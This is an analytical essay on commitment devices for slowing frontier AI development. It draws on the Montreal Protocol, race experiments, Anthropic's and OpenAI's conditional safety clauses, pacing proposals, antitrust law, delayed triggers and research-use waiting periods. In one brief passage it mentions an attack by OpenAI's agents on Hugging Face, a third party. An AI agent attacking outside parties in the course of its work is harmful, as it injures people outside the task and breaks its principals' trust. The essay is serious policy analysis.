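If the contract needs all five signatures, a developer that refuses to sign ends the agreement and gets 0, so each developer has a reason to sign. However, any one of the five can demand special terms. If the contract needs only three signatures, three developers will sign and get 1 each, while the two that stay out get 3 each. A fourth developer would get 2 by joining and 3 by staying out, so the agreement stays at three.

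A penalty of 1.5 on outsiders would change this. If three developers were already members, the fourth would get 1.5 by staying out and 2 by joining. The fifth would then get 2.5 by staying out and 3 by joining, so both would join. In 1987, governments combined a minimum-participation rule with a penalty on outsiders to protect the ozone layer.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that these gases destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century.

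The treaty was to take effect in January 1989, but only if at least eleven parties had ratified it and together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. The consumption requirement prevented eleven small states from bringing it into force alone. According to Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, the United States had wanted a threshold of 90 percent. That would have protected the parties better against competition from outsiders but given several large consumers a veto. Enough countries ratified the treaty for it to take effect on schedule.

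The treaty also penalised non-members. Its parties had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing CFCs, from countries that had not joined. Non-members could avoid these bans by showing that they met the treaty's limits. Scott Barrett, an economist, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade measures made countries want to join once enough others had. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to help them pay. China and India joined soon afterwards. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

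The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence than people sometimes claim that a treaty can overcome a prisoner's dilemma. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) argued that many governments had cut emissions voluntarily before the limits took effect, and that the treaty largely formalized what they were already willing to do. US government estimates suggested that the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs, mainly fewer cases of skin cancer, would have exceeded the costs even if it had acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes. The trade measures probably mattered most for countries that expected to gain little from a thicker ozone layer.

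The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had a participation threshold but no trade measures. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty could take effect only if Russia ratified it. Russia did so in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The treaty came into force without the United States, the largest emitter, which faced no penalty for staying out. Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target.

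An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's design by counting developers' share of the computing power used for frontier training and by denying advanced chips to those that refused to join. The circumstances would be harder to copy, because governments could estimate CFC consumption from production and trade figures, and factories could switch to other chemicals. A developer that holds back a model has no equivalent product to sell instead.

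### Models and experiments with races

Penalties could also apply only to developers that make a commitment and then break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, tests this in a model of teams racing for a prize. Skipping safety precautions makes a team faster but risks an accident that wipes out its gains. Teams copy strategies that do well, so those strategies spread through the simulated population.

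Punishing all risky development worked badly in some versions of the model, because it also discouraged risks that were worth taking for society. Han and co-authors then let teams choose whether to bind themselves to develop safely, and sanctioned only those that broke the agreement. This led to good outcomes for society in all the short races they considered, probably in part because a careful team can see which rivals have refused to sign and need not hold back for them.

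The result depends on someone noticing broken pledges and punishing them. The model also assumes that accidents harm the team that took the risk, which gives teams a reason to want an agreement. If most of the harm fell on the public, fewer developers might choose to sign.

Han also worked on the experiment reported in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, a safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. A participant who won or tied could still suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen the unsafe option. If the maximum risk was 60 percent, for example, someone who chose the unsafe option half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

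Unsafe choices were about as common with a cap of 90 percent as with a cap of 60 percent, although the researchers had expected a higher cap to make people more careful. The data also did not support their expectation that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

The findings about competition come from a later search for patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that participants copied their opponents' unsafe moves. If a participant was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the participant would play unsafe next. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* =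 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just played unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way.

If developers also copy each other, a promise to match could influence a rival, but copying spreads unsafe choices as easily as safe ones. In the simulations that accompany the experiment, starting safe and then copying the opponent did best when the cap was 90 percent. At 60 percent, starting unsafe and then copying did better, and at 10 percent, always being unsafe did best. These results assume that successful strategies spread strongly, and a much noisier version of the simulations fitted the participants' behavior better. Participants could also see what their opponent had just done, so the experiment tested matching with perfect detection.

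### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes three situations in which the company's duties depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

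| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if necessary, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety | Yes, if necessary |
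| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise in the second row resembles X's promise to wait while Y waits, which is the half of a matching arrangement that needs a commitment device. It could support restraint, because a rival would know that Anthropic has to follow if the rival invests in safety and can prove it. But the promise depends on *every* competitor at or near this level, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

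The burden of proof also differs from that in the matching game, where X waited unless it caught Y cheating. Anthropic has to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, so it can treat a careful rival like a careless one if the rival cannot prove its care. In the terms used above, this is a false alarm. If good safety work by rivals convinces Anthropic only 40 percent of the time, *q* is 0.6, and in Game A even perfect detection of cheating would not make waiting worthwhile for a rival.

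The promise in the first row applies when no rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic loses least by waiting. It doesn't give rivals a reason to be careful, and a rival that speeds up ends Anthropic's duty sooner.

Anthropic does not say how long a "significant" lead is. Because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, someone at Anthropic could conclude that a three-month lead is significant, or that the company will never have a significant lead. Anthropic itself would decide this, as well as what counts as strong evidence. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgment.

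Neither of the first two rows covers the case where a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic could still pause then, but it has not promised to.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

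OpenAI's default was stricter than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's requirements stayed in place when there was doubt about a rival. The announcement would also cause OpenAI some embarrassment, as a good escape clause should. But a rival's behavior could only loosen OpenAI's obligations, never add to them. OpenAI hardly needed to write down that it might relax its requirements in response to a reckless competitor, since it would be tempted to do that anyway. The clause was also a weak threat, because OpenAI said only that it *could* adjust its requirements.

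If every developer had such a clause, it could also excuse a general decline in safeguards. Suppose four developers have safeguards that score 10 on some scale, and a fifth releases a model with safeguards that score 3. Each of the four could drop to 4 and still be more careful than the fifth. If each drop added half a percentage point to the risk of a disaster, each developer could call its own contribution small, although together the four would have added two points.

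### Proposals to bind all the leading developers

Clauses like these leave each company to judge the others. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a joint approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

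According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the second step could be shared checkpoints. For example, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer released it or trained it further. This is an if-then commitment that several companies adopt at once. The firm also mentions limits on computing power, on how companies structure training runs, and on the use of AI to improve AI.

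According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sensibly treats neither reply as a full endorsement of the plan. A chief executive risks little by saying that the whole industry should slow down, because his own company has to do so only once the others agree.

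Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have strong reasons to fix their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That may be true of models that harm their users, but it is less convincing for an attack on a third party, like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

#### A shared measure of progress

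On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and is lower when the predictions are better.

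The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* summarises figures that OpenAI published itself. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and OpenAI expects more between 0.68 and 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and 0.8 corresponds to about 2.2.

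A common measure would give all developers the same trigger, which they have lacked so far. Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Developers test on different data, and a model that reasons step by step can become more capable without its perplexity falling. A company could therefore stay within the limit and keep improving its models in other ways. It could also hide its progress by reporting an older model's score, so someone outside the company would have to do the measuring.

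Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect (Infobae, *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes*, 2026). The news aggregator HeadTopics reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, supported the effort and published a score of 0.819 for one of his company's models on OpenAI's test data (*OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*). If that report is correct, developers can make their scores comparable, but publishing a score is a much smaller step than accepting a limit.

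#### Asking for a law

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, moved from agreements towards legislation. He proposed a law for frontier companies based on five principles, which Diario TI sets out in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
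3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and Amodei suggested no values for them. He also wants states to still be able to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply.

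By supporting such a law, Anthropic in effect offers to accept the limits if its American rivals have to accept them too. In Game A, a fine of 1.5 for rushing was enough to make both developers wait. A regulator could impose similar penalties and demand information that rivals would never give each other. Mowshowitz notes that the major developers already test their models before release, so a testing rule matters only if failing a test has consequences. Blocking the model would be such a consequence, if the regulator were willing to do this to a large company.

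President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But on 29 September he and the heads or representatives of six companies signed a one-page accord on internal safety controls and outside auditors. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, notes that the accord has no deadlines or penalties and names no auditors. The companies all signed at once, as in an assurance contract, but none took on a duty that the others could enforce.

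Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections could revive efforts to pass AI safety rules, although *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) points to a possible clash with Trump. Some lawmakers think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Common Dreams).

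### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts treat some of these as illegal whatever their effects, including agreements among competitors simply to produce less. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save an agreement to slow down if a court treated it as the first kind.

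The Supreme Court considered a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled against the society because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. AI developers could reply that they would still compete on price and quality, and would limit only the most dangerous part of their work.

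Even a public conditional pledge carries some antitrust risk. In 2004, Valassis, one of two American companies that published newspaper coupon inserts, told investors that it would stop trying to win its rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. Regulators would probably view Anthropic's appendix more favorably because it is about safety rather than prices, but it similarly makes a company's conduct depend on what its rivals do.

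Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe are good for competition and that existing law protects them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have harmed their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have described a joint effort to develop safety procedures, with later releases as a side effect.

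Joint standards can also make products worse. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing, while they worked together on emissions technology, not to do better than the law required. The minimum level of safety in an AI agreement could likewise become a maximum if every company knew that its rivals would do no more.

#### Possible exemptions

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and did not need one, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The two may have meant different conversations. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement by the antitrust agencies lets companies share technical information about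 cyberattacks. The policy statement does not clearly cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates.

Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. The department's approval would not stop customers or competitors from suing. Congress could give firmer protection by passing an antitrust exemption. By October, companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad one, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

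The main objection is that an antitrust exemption would help the companies that asked for it. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulations and an exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would decide how fast the technology should advance (Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). They have a point, since slower competition would also save the leading developers a lot of money. The objection is weaker against an agreement that limits only the most capable models, leaves smaller companies alone and lets someone outside the industry set the limits.

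A law like the one Amodei proposed in November would mostly avoid the problem. If Congress or an agency sets the limits, each company can obey them without making an agreement with its rivals. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together. But legislation takes time, so Amodei had suggested in September that companies work on voluntary standards in the meantime.

### Developers in other countries

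Neither an American law nor an agreement among American companies binds Chinese developers, but the American lead still makes a temporary agreement to slow down possible. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur. If the gap is nine months and American developers slow to two thirds of their normal speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, it would shrink by four months a year and disappear after two years and three months. At half speed, it would last eighteen months. The gap would last longer if Chinese developers also slowed down because they had fewer American advances to learn from.

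To go further, the agreement would have to include China. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei ranks the possibilities by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreed tests before release would be harder, followed by a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves and then a limit on the overall pace of development. This order fits the detection calculation. A government gains little by secretly helping terrorists build a weapon, so a modest chance of detection may deter it. It could gain a great deal by secretly training a better model, which other countries would find hard to detect.

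The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a first step that Amodei welcomed. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, considers the wider coordination needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" at present. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

China's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls even while it seeks an agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could avoid the trade measures by joining or by meeting the limits. Chip controls that stay in place whatever China does may slow Chinese developers, but they give China no reason to join an agreement.

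## Delayed triggers, waiting periods and deadlines

Developers and governments that won't accept a restraint today may accept one that starts later. A delayed trigger is a consequence decided now that takes effect on a later date, or when a later event occurs, unless someone acts to stop it.

The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a delayed commitment for workers who saved too little. *Save More Tomorrow* (2004) describes a company where many employees had turned down an adviser's suggestion to save more immediately. The adviser then offered them a plan that would put part of each future pay rise into their pensions, and 78 percent accepted. Participants could leave at any time, but 80 percent were still in the plan after their fourth pay rise. By then their average savings rate had risen from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay.

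### Why delay makes agreement easier

People give distant costs less weight. The manager from the earlier example counts anything that happens this month at full value and anything later at half. A safety rule would cost her company 10 in its first month and bring benefits of 15 afterwards. If the rule started this month, it would be worth −10 + 7.5 = −2.5 to her, and she would oppose it. If it started next year, it would be worth −5 + 7.5 = 2.5, and she would support it.

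Delay also helps developers agree to a rule when nobody knows yet whom it will burden. Suppose five developers are considering a rule that the first to build a certain kind of model must hold it back. That developer would lose 10 by doing so, but each of the five would gain 3 from the lower risk of disaster. If all are equally likely to be first, each has an expected loss of 10/5 = 2 and an expected net gain of 3 − 2 = 1, so they all agree.

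Once a delayed trigger is in place, it takes effect unless its opponents win a vote to stop it, and veto points make that vote harder to win.

A delayed rule is weak because the people who will lose under it have until the start date to cancel it. When the first month arrives, the manager values the rule at −2.5 again and wants to get rid of it, although she has learned nothing new. The five developers are in a better position because the one that gets there first now loses 7 under the rule, but the other four still gain 3 each and have a reason to defend it. If people accepted a trigger only because their losses were far off, there may be no one left to defend it when it comes due.

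Thaler and Benartzi's savers probably stayed in the plan partly because leaving took effort and nobody reminded them. Companies and legislatures, however, employ people to notice approaching costs.

### Three American triggers

#### The deficit ceilings of 1985

In December 1985, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. It set a ceiling on the federal deficit of $171.9 billion for fiscal year 1986 and lowered it to zero by 1991. If forecasts put the deficit too far above the ceiling, automatic spending cuts followed, half from defense and half from other programs. Social Security and several programs for poor people were exempt.

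The first cut, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986, less than three months after the law passed. That July the Supreme Court ruled that the official responsible for determining the size of the cuts could not have that role, because Congress had the power to remove him. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office, relaxed the ceilings and moved the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

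A $23 billion cut came due that autumn anyway, and Congress replaced it with a negotiated package. Congress later reduced a $16.1 billion cut for 1990 to about a third. For 1991 the budget office forecast a cut of more than $80 billion. Rather than make that cut, Congress replaced the fixed ceilings with limits on annual spending.

The deficit for 1990 was $221 billion, compared with an original ceiling of $36 billion and a revised one of $100 billion. A recession and the rescue of failed savings banks explain part of the gap. But the law tested only a forecast made around the start of the year, so the budget office could help the government pass the test by predicting fast growth. Congress also once moved a military payday a few days earlier, into a fiscal year whose test had already taken place.

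The law may still have helped reduce the deficit, which fell from about 5 percent of national income in 1985 to under 3 percent in 1989. Economic growth would have reduced it somewhat even without the threat of cuts.

#### The automatic cuts of 2013

The Budget Control Act of August 2011 ended a dispute over whether to let the government borrow more. It limited annual spending and assigned a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats to find at least $1.2 trillion in further savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. Half would come from defense, which Republicans wanted to protect, and half from other programs, many of which Democrats wanted to protect. Congress hoped that both parties would find the cuts unacceptable and reach a deal.

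The committee gave up in November 2011. In January 2013 Congress postponed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's amount from about $109 billion to $85 billion. The cuts took effect on 1 March. When air traffic controllers had to take unpaid leave and flights ran late, Congress took less than a week to let the aviation agency pay them from other funds.

Congress then raised the spending limits four times, each time for two years. The increases grew from about $63 billion for 2014 and 2015 to about $320 billion for 2020 and 2021.

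#### Medicare's payments to doctors

Medicare is the public health insurance program for older Americans. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that tied Medicare's spending on doctors to economic growth. If spending exceeded a target, doctors' fees would fall the following year.

A cut of about 5 percent took effect in 2002. Congress then passed 17 temporary laws to cancel the next cut, which would have been 4.4 percent, and every later one. Because the formula added up excess spending over the years, cancelling a cut usually made the next one larger. By 2012 the scheduled cut was 27 percent. In April 2015, with a 21 percent cut due, Congress repealed the formula by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

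The formula did have some use. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, an American watchdog group, has pointed out that Congress paid for most of the postponements with savings elsewhere. The approaching deadline forced members to look for those savings.

### Why some cuts took effect

Almost nobody in Congress liked the automatic cuts of 2013, but Republicans controlled the House and Democrats controlled the Senate and the presidency. Republicans wanted to replace the cuts with other cuts, Democrats wanted to replace them partly with higher taxes, and President Obama had promised to veto any law that simply cancelled them. The cuts took effect because each possible replacement was unacceptable to someone who could block it. On doctors' fees, by contrast, both parties wanted the same thing, so neither blocked changes to the formula.

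The size of a cut also seems to matter, and a well-organized group of losers can't always stop a trigger. The Budget Control Act cut Medicare's payments by 2 percent, which affected many of the same doctors who had defeated the 4.4 percent cut and the much larger ones after it. The 2 percent cut has survived, apart from a suspension during the pandemic. Congress has extended it into the 2030s, partly because it can count the savings from each extension towards the cost of something else.

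Medicare's formula for doctors' fees became harder to apply each time Congress cancelled a cut. An AI rule that made a developer pause until it had finished all its overdue safety work could have the same flaw, because the pause would get longer as the developer fell further behind. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old requirements for ASL-4 might have meant a pause of years, and the Medicare case suggests that Anthropic would have found a way to avoid one that long. Developers are more likely to keep to a wait of several weeks for each new model.

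Companies also lack the kind of disagreement that kept the 2013 cuts in place. If the few executives who benefit from cancelling a trigger also have the power to cancel it, they don't need anyone else to accept a replacement.

### The EU's postponed deadlines

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, began in February 2025. Duties for companies that make general-purpose models, including frontier developers, began that August. Rules for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as screening job applicants, and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

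In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause its AI Act for two years. A European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, and the rules for general-purpose models started on time. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original high-risk deadlines. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

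The postponement needed the consent of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments. As with doctors' fees, these veto points did not protect the old date, because neither institution wanted to defend it.

There was a reasonable argument for waiting, because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. But companies sit on the committees that write the standards, and they have little reason to hurry if lateness leads to a postponement. The Commission originally wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as outer limits. The fixed dates in the final law reduce the incentive to delay the standards, although further delays could still be used to argue for another postponement.

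Deadlines can also encourage early launches. Under the original Act, most high-risk systems on the market before the deadline had to comply only if their makers later changed the design significantly. A company could therefore avoid the rules by selling a system early and leaving its design mostly unchanged. Postponing the deadline gives companies longer to do this.

The rules that started on time apply to a small number of companies, most of them American, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers. European politicians therefore had more to lose from enforcing the high-risk rules, which probably helps explain why those rules were delayed. For the same reason, the EU may be more willing than the United States to keep deadlines for frontier developers.

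### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a commitment triggered by an event. OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

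Someone would have to estimate the probability, since it can't be observed. One forecaster might put a rival's chance at 45 percent and another at 55 percent, and they would reach opposite conclusions about whether OpenAI should stop. The rival's later success would not prove the 45 percent estimate wrong. If OpenAI waited until that success was certain, there would be little work left for it to assist with.

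OpenAI would also have to judge the rival's values and decide who was ahead. Suppose it put the rival's chance of success within two years at 60 percent and its own at 65 percent. The rival would have passed the suggested threshold, but OpenAI could say it expected to finish first.

A panel of outsiders could make these judgments every six months, and OpenAI could agree in advance to accept its conclusions. The panel members would be guessing too, but they would not lose a business by answering yes. OpenAI has come close to such an arrangement with Microsoft, an early investor. Willison (2026) traces the history of a clause under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The clause appeared to end six months later,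 before it took effect.

Microsoft had a lot of money at stake and could bargain over a vague trigger. No rival has a contract entitling it to OpenAI's help, so none can demand a clearer clause.

The Charter has some legal standing. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit parent consents to a change in the mission, but it does not list changes to the Charter among those that need notice.

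Not For Private Gain, a coalition that criticized the restructuring, concluded in November 2025 that the promise to stop and assist had survived along with the rest of the Charter. But index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out that OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles does not mention stepping aside. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and describe how it would carry it out.

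Even a clearer trigger would probably fail, because OpenAI would have to give up its main business just when AGI seemed close and investors valued that business most highly. It is hard to think of a larger sacrifice for a company to make voluntarily. The clause might matter more if OpenAI had already fallen far behind and wanted a respectable way to join a rival, but then it would not need the commitment.

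### Waiting before new models help build newer ones

Amodei's November essay proposes a much smaller trigger, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Mathur reports that a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before contributing to research on improving future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the idea to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from speeding up out of control.

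Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. The wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, but Anthropic may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

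#### How much a wait slows development

A 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the old model. If the wait lasts *w* days and research with the old model runs at a fraction *r* of its speed with the new one, researchers use the wait to do work that would have taken *wr* days with the new model, so they lose *w*(1 − *r*) days. The table shows this loss, assuming that the next model takes longer to build than the wait.

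| Speed with the old model, as a share of speed with the new one | Days lost with a 14-day wait | Days lost with a 60-day wait | Days lost with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.4 | 6 | 9 |
| 50 percent | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 percent | 12.6 | 54 | 81 |

The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that compares AI help with no help at all, the difference between one model and the next is probably smaller, and Anthropic's wait delays each model by less than a week. A delay that short makes the wait easy for a company to adopt alone, but does little to slow development at present.

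A waiting period has more effect the more each model improves on the last. If a new model could build its successor in a few days, and older models were nearly useless by comparison, the wait would almost entirely determine the pace of development. A company could then produce at most about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. This supports the comparison with a control rod. However, companies would also be most tempted to cancel the wait in this situation, and Anthropic could cancel its own at any time.

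The wait is also supposed to give people time to study a new model before it affects the next one. How much time it adds depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If Anthropic already spends ten days testing a model before allowing staff to use it, a 14-day wait adds only four days.

#### Ways around a wait

A company could avoid a waiting period by deciding that a new model doesn't advance the frontier. It could release ten small improvements instead of one large one and claim that none of them was significant. It could also delay declaring that training had finished and use the unfinished model for research in the meantime.

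The exemption for safety work is sensible but hard to police. For example, Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practice on, to make its models better aligned. These improvements can also make models more capable. An outside evaluator with access to the company's internal records might be able to tell which purpose a project mainly served, but many projects will serve both.

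#### What happens when the wait ends

Under Amodei's proposal, the wait would end unless an agency extended it. American merger law has worked this way since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but if officials do nothing, the companies can go ahead.

Allowing a model's release if the agency misses its deadline protects companies from indefinite delay. But an agency with too few experts would let most models through, so developers would benefit from keeping it short of staff. If a model instead had to wait for the agency's approval, developers would want the agency to have enough people to decide quickly. Officials might then hold up harmless models to avoid blame.

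Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objecting that the whole plan depends on the regulator and does nothing to check the regulator's own goals. The objection is strongest if extensions can continue indefinitely. A law could require a court or a second agency to approve any wait longer than, say, six months.

Rivals not bound by the rule would keep developing models during the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited its latest model's gains to self-improvement. A company can tolerate losing a few days per model to such a rival, but probably not 45 days when the leading companies are only months apart. This is a reason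 to put the longer wait into law.

### Triggers set by date, capability and incident

A company can't dispute that a fixed date has passed, but the date is only a guess about when the restraint will be needed. If AI develops faster than legislators expected, the restraint takes effect too late, and if AI develops more slowly, companies have a good argument for postponement. Companies can also game the date by lobbying to move it or by launching products just before it.

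A capability trigger follows the risk more closely, but somebody has to measure the capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November shared limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had proposed. The criteria for crossing the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models.

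The limits could change as confidence in safety methods grew. That would keep them from becoming outdated, but it would also let companies raise a limit just as they reached it, as Congress did with the deficit ceilings. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code. The president's budget office had a similar advantage when it forecast the deficit that determined whether its own government faced cuts.

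A company can also pass a capability threshold before deciding what should follow, in which case the delayed trigger still requires a new decision. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had promised to update its safety framework before any model reached the critical level, because it had not yet written the safeguards for that level. OpenAI then rated Astra critical for cyberattacks without making the update. It did add protections, but it had to choose them under pressure, with a product launch approaching.

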